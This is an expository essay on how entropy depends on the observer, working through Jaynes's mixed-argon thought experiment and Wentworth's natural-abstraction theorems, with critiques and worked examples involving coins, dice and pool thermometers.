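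Many textbooks credit quantum theory with the solution because, unlike classical physics, it treats particles of the same kind as indistinguishable. Jaynes wrote in the 1965 paper that this solution was well known. By 1992 he had changed his mind, having found what he took to be a complete explanation in Gibbs's early work. On this explanation, the jump comes from a change in what people mean by putting the gases back as they were. For two different gases, it means getting each kind back to its own side, which takes some effort. For a single gas, nobody requires each molecule to return to its original side, and putting the partition back is enough to restore everything we were measuring.

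Jaynes then imagined that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment anyone can do today. The only difference is that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an element so rare that nobody has discovered it yet, and A1 does not. Physicists today assign zero entropy to mixing two samples of argon, and all their measurements agree with this. If one sample is pure A1 and the other pure A2, they have no way to find out.

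In the next century, somebody discovers Whifnium. It is now possible to fill one half of a box with A1 and the other with A2 on purpose, and anyone who does so will assign an increase in entropy to the mixing. With $n$ moles in total, of which a fraction $f$ is A1, the increase is

$$\Delta S = -nR\left[f\ln f + (1-f)\ln(1-f)\right],$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. For half a mole of each, this is $R\ln 2$, or about 5.8 J/K.

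For equal amounts, the formula comes from counting arrangements. Before the mixing, someone who knows about the two kinds knows that all the A1 molecules are on the left and all the A2 molecules are on the right. Afterwards, each of the $N$ molecules could be on either side, so $W$ has grown by a factor of $2^N$ and the entropy has grown by $k_B\ln 2^N = Nk_B\ln 2$, which is $R\ln 2$ for one mole, or one bit per molecule. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also describes the mixing as a loss of information about which side of the partition each molecule is on.

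Someone who has never heard of the two kinds counts the microstates differently. They know that half of the molecules are on the left, but not which ones. There are nearly $2^N$ ways to choose that half, so this person has to allow for about as many microstates before the mixing as after it. For them, the change in entropy is zero, apart from a correction that is negligible for a mole of gas. Every atom may follow the same path in both cases.

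### Getting work out of the mixing

Jaynes saw that this might look like bookkeeping. If the 5.8 J/K is more than a figment of somebody's imagination, it should make a difference to something that people can measure. Thermodynamics predicts that it does. Anyone who could carry out the same mixing slowly and reversibly at a constant temperature $T$ should get an amount of work

$$W_{\text{out}} = T\,\Delta S.$$

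At about room temperature (298 K), this is roughly 1,700 joules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person about two and a half metres.

To collect it, Jaynes replaces the partition with pistons. A2 can pass through a piston made of Whifnium, because it dissolves in the metal on one side and comes out on the other. A1 can't. If the experimenter puts a Whifnium piston beside the partition and takes the partition away, A2 spreads through the piston until its pressure is equal on both sides, and from then on it exerts no net push. The A1 on the left still pushes the piston to the right. The experimenter lets the piston move slowly, while heat flows in from the surroundings to keep the temperature constant, and the A1 expands from half of the box to all of it. The work from this expansion is

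$$W_1 = n_1RT\ln\frac{V}{V_1} \approx 0.5 \times 8.314 \times 298 \times \ln 2 \approx 860 \text{ J}.$$

This is only half of the predicted amount, because the A2 spread out without pushing anything. To get the rest, Jaynes's physicists discover another element, Whafnium, which lets A1 through and blocks A2. With both pistons in place of the partition, the A1 pushes the Whifnium piston to the right while the A2 pushes the Whafnium piston to the left, and each delivers 860 J. The mixed gas collects between them. At the end, the argon has the same temperature, pressure and energy as at the start, so all the energy for the work has come from the surroundings as heat.

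This is a strange sight for someone who doesn't know about the two kinds of argon. The second law says that total entropy can't decrease, and one consequence is that no process can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn it all into work with no other effect. The uninformed observer has just watched this happen. The two observers' accounts, for half a mole of each gas, are as follows:

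| Change in entropy (J/K) | Free mixing, uninformed | Free mixing, informed | Mixing with pistons, uninformed | Mixing with pistons, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 0 | +5.8 | 0 | +5.8 |
| Surroundings | 0 | 0 | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Total | 0 | +5.8 | −5.8 | 0 |

The observers agree about the entropy change in the surroundings, because both can measure the heat there, but they disagree about the entropy change in the argon. For the informed observer, mixing the gases with pistons doesn't violate the second law and is reversible. Pushing the pistons slowly back to the middle takes 1,700 J of work, separates the gases and returns the heat to the surroundings.

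The informed observer could be surprised in the same way. Jaynes imagines a third person who knows that A2 is itself a mixture of two gases and can tell them apart using another new element, Whoofnium. This could continue indefinitely, because a physical system always has more macroscopic degrees of freedom than anyone is controlling or observing. Jaynes therefore restates the second law to say that nobody can *reproducibly* decrease entropy by manipulating the macrovariables they have chosen. Under this version, an experimenter who sees an apparent violation should look for an overlooked variable before announcing it.

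### Why neither observer is wrong

On Jaynes's account, entropy is a property of the class of microstates compatible with the chosen macrovariables, and measures the size of that class. Two experimenters who choose different macrovariables can therefore assign different entropies to the same microstate without either making a mistake. Energy, by contrast, is a property of the microstate itself.

The uninformed observer's zero is correct for every experiment that uses only the macrovariables on their list, even after the discovery of Whifnium. The informed observer can also keep using it for any work that doesn't involve the new pistons. Jaynes mentions that the discovery of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses, nearly made his story come true and left textbook writers confused about whether to count the entropy of mixing them. Ordinary chlorine is about three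 parts chlorine-35 to one part chlorine-37, so the formula above gives an entropy of mixing of about 4.7 J/K per mole of atoms. Chemists who had never heard of isotopes left this out and got the right answers, because the isotopes went into their reactions and came out in practically the same proportions. Someone who wants to separate the isotopes has to include it, because it determines the minimum work required.

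Still, the uninformed observer is wrong if they add that no apparatus could ever get work out of this box by mixing its contents, because the pistons do. Jaynes's verdict that nobody is in error applies to the two entropy values, each taken together with its list of variables, but not to an observer's belief that their list is complete.

### The catch of fish

Jaynes was writing against people who rejected any link between entropy and information. They argued that such a link would make entropy "subjective" and therefore unrelated to experimental facts. He replied that the number of fish you can catch is an objective experimental fact, yet it depends on how much you know about the behaviour of fish, such as where they feed in the evening.

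In the comparison, the catch corresponds to the work someone can get out of a system. Jaynes called it a platitude that this work depends on what they know about the microstate, since that knowledge lets them identify which interactions will extract energy. He added that entropy could not predict the available work if it did not represent this kind of information. The 1,700 J can lift a weight, and even an observer who knows nothing about A1 and A2 can see it rise.

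This is a good reply to the charge that whatever depends on information must be imaginary or a matter of taste. It does not make entropy a property of the gas alone, and Jaynes did not intend it to. The energy of the argon in the box is the quantity most like the number of fish in the lake, which doesn't depend on anyone's skill. The catch depends on both the lake and the angler, including the angler's equipment as well as knowledge. Someone who knows exactly where the fish are but has no rod or net would catch nothing.

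### From knowledge to control

Through most of the argon story, Jaynes explains the new entropy by what people have learned. Near the end, he writes that this greater knowledge corresponds exactly to "our greater capabilities of control" over the process, because the knowledge results from those capabilities. With a Whifnium piston, the experimenter can set the piston's position, which adds a macrovariable to the list. He thought it would be astonishing if this new ability did not let people extract more work.

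In this story, the discovery of Whifnium both reveals the two kinds of argon and provides the means of separating them. But someone could have the knowledge without the means. Suppose a physicist today receives a letter from the future, which she has good reason to trust, saying that the argon in the left half of her box is pure A1 and the argon in the right half is pure A2. Her probabilities over the microstates change as much as they would have after the discovery of Whifnium, and she now assigns $R\ln 2$ to the mixing. But she can't collect any of the 1,700 joules, because she has no Whifnium.

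Bhattacharjee, Ray and Šafránek (2025), in *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems*, worked out a precise version of this situation. They define an observer by a measurement, which sorts the possible states of a system into groups that the observer can't see inside. If the measurement finds the system in group $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the group contains $V_i$ states, the entropy for that observer is

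$$S = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i + \sum_i p_i\ln V_i.$$

The left-hand sum is the uncertainty about which group the system is in, and the right-hand sum is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the group. If two observers assign slightly different entropies to the same state, the one who assigns the lower entropy can extract more work, by approximately $k_BT$ times the difference, where $T$ is a temperature that depends on what the observer can measure. But if an observer learns that a gas contains two types of particle and still can't tell them apart in any measurement, the entropy they assign jumps because they have more states to allow for, while the work they can extract stays the same.

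Extracting the work takes information as well as equipment. Suppose someone has both pistons, with the Whifnium one on the right, but doesn't know which gas is on which side. If A1 is on the right, the gases press the pistons together instead of driving them apart, and no work comes out until the person finds out why and swaps the pistons. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* makes the general point that nobody could extract the work in a controlled way without information about which side each gas is on. *Thermodynamics of static* (2016) likewise concludes that the entropy of mixing depends both on an observer's ability to identify the gases and on the information the observer already has.

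Knowing the states of all the molecules in a glass of hot water would reduce the entropy that you assign to the water to zero. *Entropy and Temperature*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the claim that the water would then be cold "in a genuinely thermodynamic sense", and that you could take electricity out of it and leave an ice cube behind. The claim assumes that you also have the machine you would need to get the electricity, one that could act on some $10^{25}$ molecules according to a list of their states before collisions made the list out of date.

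The same gap affects $W$, the volume that was supposed to measure both ignorance and control in Jaynes's 1965 paper. The two measures agree if the experimenter knows only what they have set, such as the temperature and volume. If a colleague then gives them a precise measurement that nobody can act on or reproduce, their ignorance shrinks but their control stays the same. Entropy then depends on the observer in two senses, through what they know and through what they can control, and the two can give different values.

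Control is harder to define than the argon example suggests. In *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020) compared an informed observer with an "ignorant" one for two gases that differ only in a property they call spin. Both observers can act on the particles' positions, but only the informed one can measure their spins, and neither can change them. In classical physics, they recovered Jaynes's result that the ignorant observer gets no more work from two different gases than from one. In quantum physics, the ignorant observer usually gets more. When the gases are large and spread thinly over many possible positions, the ignorant observer can get as much as the informed one.

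The reason is that when two identical quantum particles swap both position and spin, the mathematical description of the whole must either stay the same or change only its sign, depending on the type of particle. Because of this rule, the pattern of the spins constrains the pattern of the positions, and a machine that acts only on positions can respond to a difference in spin without measuring it. In this simplified model, the particles don't interact and every position has the same energy. The ignorant observer also needs extremely fine control over the joint quantum state of all the particles, far beyond what a piston can do. The argon example still holds in classical physics. But Jaynes inferred that an observer who can't tell two gases apart can't extract work from their difference, and Yadin and colleagues show that this doesn't hold in general. Calculating how much work an observer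 can extract requires specifying the operations that the observer can carry out.

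## What do the results on natural abstraction assume about probability?

On Jaynes's account, a crystal has a definite entropy only once someone has chosen the macrovariables used to describe it. Each of Wentworth's theorems similarly starts from a given joint probability distribution over the parts of a system and derives something about the system's summaries. The theorems differ in whose distribution they use and how much agreement about it they require.

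### Abstractions in exponential form

Anyone who knows the temperature of a gas can assign a probability to each microstate with a very short formula, the canonical distribution. In May 2022, Wentworth suggested that natural abstractions in general might work like this.

He starts from a causal model of the low-level state $X_L$. This is a network in which each variable $X_i$ depends directly on only a few others, its parents $X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}$, which in a physical system would be things close by. If $X_H$ is the high-level summary, his conjecture is that

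$$P[X_L \mid X_H] = \frac{1}{Z}\,P[X_L]\; e^{\lambda(X_H)\cdot\sum_i f_i(X_i,\,X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})}.$$

This is the general maximum-entropy solution, with $P[X_L]$ as the reference measure. Each $f_i$ is a local quantity, such as the energy of one molecule, and the constraints fix the expected totals. The multipliers $\lambda$ carry the same information as the summary. In a gas, the total is the energy and the multiplier is $-\beta$, so the summary is the temperature.

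Wentworth wanted the conjecture to be true because it would make abstractions much easier to compute. A piece of a chair made of 100 patches of wood, each with 10 possible states, has $10^{100}$ possible low-level states, too many to list a probability for each. The exponential form needs only a local function for each patch and a few multipliers, in addition to the causal model.

However, any distribution fits the exponential form if we allow enough functions. For each value $m$ of the summary, we can define $f_m(x) = \ln\frac{P(x|m)}{P(x)}$ and give it a multiplier of 1 when the summary is $m$ and 0 otherwise. This works as long as the summary never rules a state out completely. The conjecture is interesting only if a few functions are enough and each is a sum of local terms.

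### Mixing across layers

One of Wentworth's two arguments for the conjecture uses the nested layers of the Telephone Theorem. Let $X$ be the original thing and $M_n$ the state of the $n$th layer. Someone who sees only layer $n+1$ doesn't know exactly what state the layer before it was in. Their prediction about $X$ is therefore a weighted average of the predictions they would make from each possibility:

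$$P[X \mid M_{n+1}] = \sum_{M_n} P[X \mid M_n]\,P[M_n \mid M_{n+1}].$$

Averaging distributions tends to raise entropy. Suppose one state of the nearer layer makes heads certain and another makes tails certain. Each prediction has zero entropy, but someone further out who thinks the two states are equally probable has one bit of uncertainty. On average, entropy can't fall from one layer to the next.

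Expected values can survive this. If some quantity $f(X)$ has an expected value of 5 under every distribution in the mixture, it also has an expected value of 5 under the mixture. Wentworth therefore looks for quantities with

$$E[f(X) \mid M_n] = E[f(X) \mid M_{n+1}],$$

and he expects the entropy of everything else to keep rising until it is as high as these expected values allow. The distribution then has the exponential form, for the same reason that the die with an average of 4.5 did.

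This would help with a puzzle he raised in the AXRP interview. Maximum-entropy distributions appear throughout statistics and physics, and their constraints are always on expected values, although other kinds are easy to invent. If information gets lost through averaging, it makes sense that the surviving constraints are on the quantities that averaging preserves.

Wentworth called the argument "hand-wavy" and not a proper proof, though he had checked the result by computer on small systems. One difficulty is the step from rising entropy to maximum entropy. The Telephone Theorem implies that the whole distribution $P[X \mid M_n]$ eventually converges. Once it has, the expected value of *every* function of $X$ passes unchanged to the next layer, and only one distribution satisfies all of those constraints. The argument is useful only if constraints on a few functions are enough to determine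 the distribution, which it doesn't establish. Wentworth's main complaint was that the layers form a single line, so the argument cannot show that the conserved quantities are sums of local terms spread out in space.

### Resampling

His other argument, which doesn't use layers, relies on a procedure from *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. Wentworth starts with a set of variables, their joint distribution and a value for each variable. He picks a variable at random, throws away its value, and draws a new one from its distribution given the values of all the others. After many repetitions, any information that remains about the starting values must have been in more than one variable.

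For example, somebody tosses a coin and writes down the result. If the record is always right, resampling never loses the result, because the coin and the record each determine the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each new draw of one has a 10% chance of not matching the other, and after 20 alternating draws the coin agrees with its original value only about 51% of the time.

In a finite system where no combination of values has zero probability, repeated resampling eventually removes all the information, so Wentworth considers infinitely large systems. But the result can then depend on how the limits are taken. With 10,000 measurements of a stick, each with an error of about a millimetre, the estimated length drifts by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre in each round of resampling. It has hardly moved after 100 rounds, but has drifted by a millimetre or more after 10,000.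 Whether the length is preserved as both numbers increase depends on whether the number of rounds grows faster than the number of measurements. Wentworth wrote that he would mostly ignore such subtleties and hope for a mathematician to clean them up.

Every draw uses the joint distribution, so the choice of distribution matters throughout. One of Wentworth's examples was the genomes of randomly chosen people. A reader complained that he couldn't tell which distribution Wentworth meant, because any one person has only one genome. Suppose 10% of a population carries a certain mutation. Someone who already knows that figure and treats the people as independent draws learns nothing about one genome from another, so there is no redundant information. Someone who doesn't know the figure learns about it from each genome, and would get nearly the same estimate from any large part of the sample. The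 redundant information therefore depends on what the observer knows, even though the genomes are the same.

To get from resampling to the exponential form, Wentworth needed a result from the 1930s, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It concerns repeated independent measurements of the same thing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation of the measurements summarise everything they reveal about the thing, whether there are ten measurements or ten million. The theorem shows that a summary of fixed size like this exists only for distributions of the exponential form. (It assumes that the range of possible values doesn't itself depend on what one is trying to find out.)

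Wentworth generalised the theorem to networks of variables that influence one another, and Chan, Lang and Jenner give a formal proof of his version in *Natural Abstractions*, apart from some technical conditions. In the general version, a few "exceptional" variables may escape the exponential form. His argument for the conjecture then goes as follows:

1. Start from a state $X^0$ and resample for a long time to reach a state $X$.
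2. Suppose that a short summary of $X$ contains everything that $X$ still reveals about $X^0$.
3. Suppose also that $P[X \mid X^0]$ is still local, with each variable depending directly only on the neighbours it had in the original model.
4. The generalised theorem then gives $P[X \mid X^0]$ the exponential form, except for the exceptional variables.

Wentworth said he had no way to get rid of the exceptions, and assumed for convenience that there were none. Resampling and the nested layers pick out the same abstractions when conservation is perfect and the distance is infinite, but he didn't know whether they still do under realistic approximations, and he had no efficient way to check in large systems.

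The third step had a much bigger problem. Wentworth sketched a proof of it in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, but he later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong. He also gave an 80% chance that the maximum-entropy statement itself is false. This was in early 2023, less than a year after he had told Filan that exponential distributions were basically the ones to use for abstraction. His proof sketch that distant parts of a system are independent given whatever resampling conserves relied on the same locality result, so that claim lost its support too.

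The canonical distribution of a gas does not depend on any of this, because Gibbs and Jaynes derived it in other ways. But the attempt to show that abstractions in general must resemble it failed.

### Where the prior enters

Even if the conjecture holds for some systems, it describes only the *form* of a conditional distribution. The formula contains $P[X_L]$, the distribution over low-level states before anyone learns the summary, and maximising entropy does not supply that distribution.

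The die shows how much difference this can make. Someone who starts with equal probabilities for all six faces, and learns that the average is 4.5, gives a six a probability of 0.35. Someone else is sure that the die only lands on two, four or six, and starts with equal probabilities for those. Given the same average, this person gives them probabilities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. Both distributions have the form $p(x)\,e^{\lambda x}/Z$, but $\lambda$ is 0.37 for the first person and 0.19 for the second.

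Wentworth chose this version of the rule deliberately, and wrote that people should almost always maximise entropy relative to a prior. He also thought that including the prior shouldn't matter in the argument from layers, because he expected $E[\ln P[X] \mid M_n]$ to be one of the conserved quantities. If so, we can get distributions of the same form by using $\ln P[X]$ in a constraint instead of using $P[X]$ as the reference measure. But we have to know $P[X]$ to write that constraint down, so the calculation still needs the prior.

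### When one agent's concepts determine another's

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorems require neither the exponential form nor an infinite sequence of layers. Their distribution also explicitly belongs to two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who reason with probabilities and update them on evidence. Each has learned a model of the same environment. The models make identical predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's.

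They present this as a version of a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures, so what guarantees that the concepts of one correspond to anything in the other?

Their central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let $\Lambda$ be a variable that makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent once it is known, and let $\Lambda'$ be a variable that can be worked out from either of them alone. Then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. Intuitively, anything the two parts have in common must have come through $\Lambda$, and they have $\Lambda'$ in common. When both conditions hold exactly, a short proof is possible:

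1. Either part is enough to work out $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.
2. Given $\Lambda$, the parts are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$.
3. But these are the same variable, so given $\Lambda$, $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself.
4. Only a constant is independent of itself. Once we know $\Lambda$, there is therefore only one value that $\Lambda'$ can have.

For the two coins glued to a strip of card, the shared face is redundant because either coin reveals it. Any variable that makes the coins independent must therefore determine which face they show.

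Translation is therefore guaranteed if Alice's latent is natural. Her latent is then redundant, and Bob's is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's latent determines hers. Alice can rely on this without knowing which mediator Bob uses. If they both use natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's guarantee requires a natural latent. Bob can use the complete state of $X_1$ as his latent, since conditioning on $X_1$ trivially makes the two parts independent. Alice's guarantee then holds only if her latent is a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of each part, as the redundancy condition requires.

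When Chan, Lang and Jenner objected to the infinite limits in the earlier theorems, Wentworth replied that he totally agreed and had been working on it. The 2025 theorems apply to a finite number of parts and allow for errors. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains given $\Lambda$ is at most

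$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

For Carol and her two batches of coin flips, the redundancy error was 0.058 bits and mediation was exact, so the coin's bias determines the median of a batch to within about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of parts increases. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate parts.

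A strict reading of the redundancy condition excludes the exact temperature of a gas, because no chunk of gas determines it to infinitely many decimal places. Somebody has to choose a precision, such as a hundredth of a degree, and the rounded temperature can then satisfy the condition unless the exact value is very close to the boundary between two rounded values.

The theorems don't guarantee that a natural latent exists. Suppose that two fair coins match 90% of the time. Using the first coin's face as the latent makes the coins independent given the latent, but seeing the second coin still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent. Using no latent meets the redundancy condition perfectly, but leaves the coins sharing 0.53 bits of information. Neither choice comes close to meeting both conditions. A gas does much better because each chunk contains so many molecules, which is a property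 of the gas's probability distribution. The theorems take that distribution as an input.

The theorems also don't prove that minds will use natural latents where these exist. Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the theory and found no theorem implying that different minds converge on the same abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds should favor natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the parts share, so it should suit a mind with limited capacity. It should also suit a mind that can't rely on any one input, because it is the largest variable that every part reveals. This argument is plausible, but it is a claim about how minds develop and doesn't follow from the theorems.

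### Agreement about predictions

Alice and Bob have to agree on the *predictive distribution*, the probabilities an agent assigns to observable quantities, whatever hidden variables its model contains:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B].$$

This requirement is weak in one way, because they may disagree about everything else. But they must agree on the joint distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$, not just on the distribution of each one.

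Suppose Alice knows that the two coins are glued together and Bob doesn't. They agree that each coin has a 50% chance of showing heads. For Alice, the shared face is a natural latent. Bob believes the coins are independent, so he needs no latent to explain a connection, and his model may contain nothing that corresponds to the shared face. Alice's concept is not a function of any of his. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply to them. Their latents depend on the observer here because Alice and Bob know different things.

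Wentworth and Lorell treat the agreement as something the agents have reached by learning, which is often reasonable. If Bob watches somebody toss the glued pair a few dozen times, he will notice that the coins always match, unless he ruled that out from the start. In science, people with different theories often make the same predictions, at least about things they have all measured many times.

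However, the theorem depends heavily on this assumption. Its error terms allow mediation and redundancy to hold approximately, but none of them allows for a difference between Alice's predictions and Bob's. The mathematics is also the same whether they agree because they have both learned the true frequencies of a repeatable process or because they have the same gaps in their information about a single event.

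### Agreement about the parts

Alice and Bob also have to divide the observables in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the agents can agree, or converge, on some division into $X_1$ and $X_2$. They usually picture parts that are separate in space or time, but the proofs don't require this.

Chan, Lang and Jenner had already criticised the theory for its dependence on the choice of variables. They describe two particles on a line whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Either particle's position reveals the sign of the other's, so the sign is redundant. But physicists can also describe the system by its centre of mass and the particles' separation, and in those variables the redundant information disappears.

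To see how this happens, suppose that both particles are near $+1$ or both are near $-1$, with equal probability, and that each has its own small, normally distributed error:

$$X_1 = S + e_1, \qquad X_2 = S + e_2, \qquad S = \pm 1.$$

The two positions share one bit of information, the value of $S$. The centre of mass is $S + (e_1 + e_2)/2$ and the separation is $e_1 - e_2$. If the errors have the same spread, their sum and difference are independent, so the centre of mass and the separation share no information. Anyone can convert one description into the other without losing information. The probabilities describe the same state of knowledge in both, and only the division into parts differs.

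Wentworth answered that we can change the description of a single part, or of a group we treat as one part, by relabelling its states, without changing how much information it shares with the rest. For the resampling definition, he proposed redrawing small groups of variables together, so that two tightly linked variables can't preserve information just by restoring each other. This is correct, but the centre of mass combines different parts, so relabelling doesn't cover it.

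A defender of the theory can also appeal to locality. Each particle is in a particular place and interacts with what is near it, while the separation between two distant particles has no location. This is a good reason to prefer the positions, and it comes from physics rather than from anyone's interests. But it is an extra premise, because the natural latent theorems hold equally well for either pair of variables.

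Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that information theory doesn't account for how hard a calculation is. Some functions, such as those used in cryptography, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent is a scrambled version of Alice's, their mutual information is as high as it can be, yet Alice might never recover her concept from his. The 2025 theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone could find it or carry it out. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

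### A God's-eye model or somebody inside the world

Alice and Bob's distribution is their own, but it is harder to tell whose distribution the earlier work uses. Replying to a reader in the comments on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth said that he was working entirely in a "God's eye" model, and that he expected an agent inside the model could usefully measure only the natural abstractions. In such a model, the joint distribution describes the whole world rather than any inhabitant's beliefs about it.

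But a God who knew the exact microstate of a deterministic world would be certain of everything. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner about a kind of uncertainty that could remain even then. Someone who knows the complete low-level state of the universe could look for the shortest computer program that outputs it. Several programs of almost the same length might output it, with much the same structure but different values for their internal variables. The state would then leave those latent values slightly uncertain. This uncertainty can't provide the probabilities that the theorems need, because if the state is certain, so are $X_1$ and $X_2$, and there is no shared uncertainty for the latent to explain.

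Mathematics raises a similar difficulty. Wentworth told Filan in the AXRP interview that his framework does not handle concepts like that of a group, even though mathematicians use them everywhere and they are clearly natural abstractions. The framework identifies abstractions from how uncertain things depend on each other, but an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty about which theorems are true. Wentworth hoped that a more general mathematical language would solve this.

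In his answers to Filan about the physical case, Wentworth placed the uncertainty in people and their instruments, which can't distinguish every state of a billiard table. Filan pointed out that in a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting positions have large effects later, so the later positions are in a sense an extremely good measurement of the earlier ones. He asked why a person, who is part of the same physical world, doesn't end up with such a measurement.

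Wentworth replied with a simple model in which the state of a system is a single number written in binary. The first 10 digits at one moment depend on the first 11 digits a step earlier, the first 12 digits two steps earlier, and so on. After 99 steps, they depend on the first 109 digits of the starting state. But 10 binary digits can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities, while 109 digits can distinguish about $6 \times 10^{32}$. The later digits depend on nearly every detail of the starting state but contain hardly any information about it. In the extreme case, a single digit might flip whenever any one of a hundred earlier digits flips, and someone who saw it would still know almost nothing about any of them individually.

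So chaos can make the present depend on the past without letting anyone infer the past from a small part of the present. This argument assumes that people see the leading digits and miss the rest. Jeffrey Heninger made the related point, in a comment on Wentworth's *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?* (2023), that we can usually measure the higher-order bits of a quantity without measuring the lower-order ones. That is true of rulers and eyes, and probably of most instruments, but it depends on how we measure as well as on how billiard balls behave.

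Wentworth explains probabilities in terms of what people can't know. This is very close to Jaynes's view, although Wentworth didn't present it as a theory of what probability is. His explanation also fits the 2025 theorems better than the God's-eye model does, because Alice and Bob are agents who learn from what they observe.

Another reader of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* argued that, to draw a new value for a patch of a gear under the resampling definition, we have to use our own understanding of physics to predict that patch from the others. If the universe contains no real randomness, he reasoned, the procedure depends on the observer who makes the prediction, and the abstractions it produces may too.

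## How would an ignorance reading let the observer back in?

The reader who said that the abstractions of a gear depend on whoever predicts its patches was making an argument with a simple general form:

1. We compute natural abstractions from a probability distribution.
2. On the ignorance reading, that distribution describes an observer's information.
3. So natural abstractions depend on the observer.

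The post *Entropy and Temperature* contains a similar argument about a gas. Probability is in the mind, entropy is a function of probabilities, and temperature is a derivative of entropy, so temperature is in the mind too.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that the abstraction changes when the distribution does. Two observers could start from different probabilities and compute the same abstraction, just as two surveyors who measure from different zero levels will give each mountain a different height but agree on which is highest. The premise holds for only some changes to the distribution.

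### Four places where an observer can enter

Observers can differ in at least four ways that might affect the result:

- They may know different things, as when Mr. B knew how often the die landed on six and Mr. A didn't.
- They may constrain different variables, as in the two sets of experiments on the Rochelle salt.
- They may use different reference measures, as when one person gives equal weight to the eleven totals of two dice and another to the 36 pairs of faces.
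- They may divide the world into different parts.

Knowledge, constrained variables and the reference measure all affect the distribution. The division into parts doesn't change the distribution, but it affects what we compute from it. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a photograph of a bike. If the parts are small patches of the bike, each patch reveals the bike's colour, so the colour is redundant. If the parts are instead the photograph's red, green and blue layers, each layer shows the bike's outline, but no single layer is enough to work out the colour. The photograph and everyone's beliefs about it are the same in both cases.

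In an earlier explanation of the idea, Wentworth and Lorell describe how to check whether something is a natural latent "over some particular parts of the world (under your intuitive models)". The phrase refers to both a division of the world into parts and somebody's beliefs.

### Two thermometers in a pool

Suppose that a swimming pool has a thermometer at each end. The water is well mixed, so both ends have the same temperature $S$, but each thermometer adds its own random error with a variance of 1:

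$$X_1 = S + e_1, \qquad X_2 = S + e_2.$$

Three people expect the water in a pool to be 27°C. A visitor is guessing, and gives the temperature a variance of 9, or a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The lifeguard checks the pool every day and gives the temperature a variance of 0.1. An engineer has just measured it with an excellent instrument and knows it is exactly 27°C.

If all the distributions are normal and $v$ is the variance that someone gives to the temperature, then for that person the two readings have a correlation $\rho$ and share $I$ bits of information, where

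$$\rho = \frac{v}{v+1}, \qquad I(X_1;X_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2).$$

After seeing the near thermometer read 30°C, the people expect very different readings at the far end of the pool, as the right-hand column shows.

| Observer | Variance of the temperature | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Expected far reading (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 9 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 29.7 |
| Lifeguard | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 27.3 |
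| Engineer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.0 |

The visitor concludes that the pool is probably warm, while the lifeguard mostly attributes the reading to thermometer error. The engineer learns nothing about the far thermometer's reading, because only the temperature connects the thermometers, and she already knows it.

So the amount of information the readings share depends heavily on who is calculating it. But the temperature mediates between the readings for all three observers, because given the temperature, only the two independent errors are left. The observers differ only in how much they still have to learn about the temperature.

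The general reason is that the exact mediation and redundancy conditions for a latent $\Lambda$ don't contain $P(\Lambda)$, the probabilities of the latent's own values. If both conditions hold exactly for one observer, they also hold for anyone who disagrees only about how probable those values are, as long as that person doesn't allow values the first observer had ruled out. For such disagreements, the missing premise is false because the abstraction stays the same when the distribution changes.

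However, the approximate conditions average the errors over the values of $\Lambda$, so $P(\Lambda)$ matters again. That is why the redundancy of Carol's median depended on how sure she was that the coin was fair. In the pool example, leaving the temperature out of the model gives a mediation error equal to the mutual information between the two thermometers, which is 1.20 bits for the visitor and only 0.006 bits for the lifeguard. If we ignore errors below 0.01 bits, the lifeguard can treat the thermometers as unrelated and do without the concept of the pool's temperature, at least for this purpose.

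The readings in this example are also too noisy for the temperature to be a good natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post from 2026, points out that mutual information gives an amount in bits but doesn't show that any variable carries those bits. Its sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, connects the redundancy and mediation conditions to two older measures of common information. The Gács–Körner measure counts only what each person could work out for certain from their own reading. For the visitor it is zero, because any reading at one end is compatible with any reading at the other. Wyner's measure is the least information a variable must carry about the readings to make them independent, and for the visitor it is 2.12 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal, and even one percent of noise makes them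 differ.

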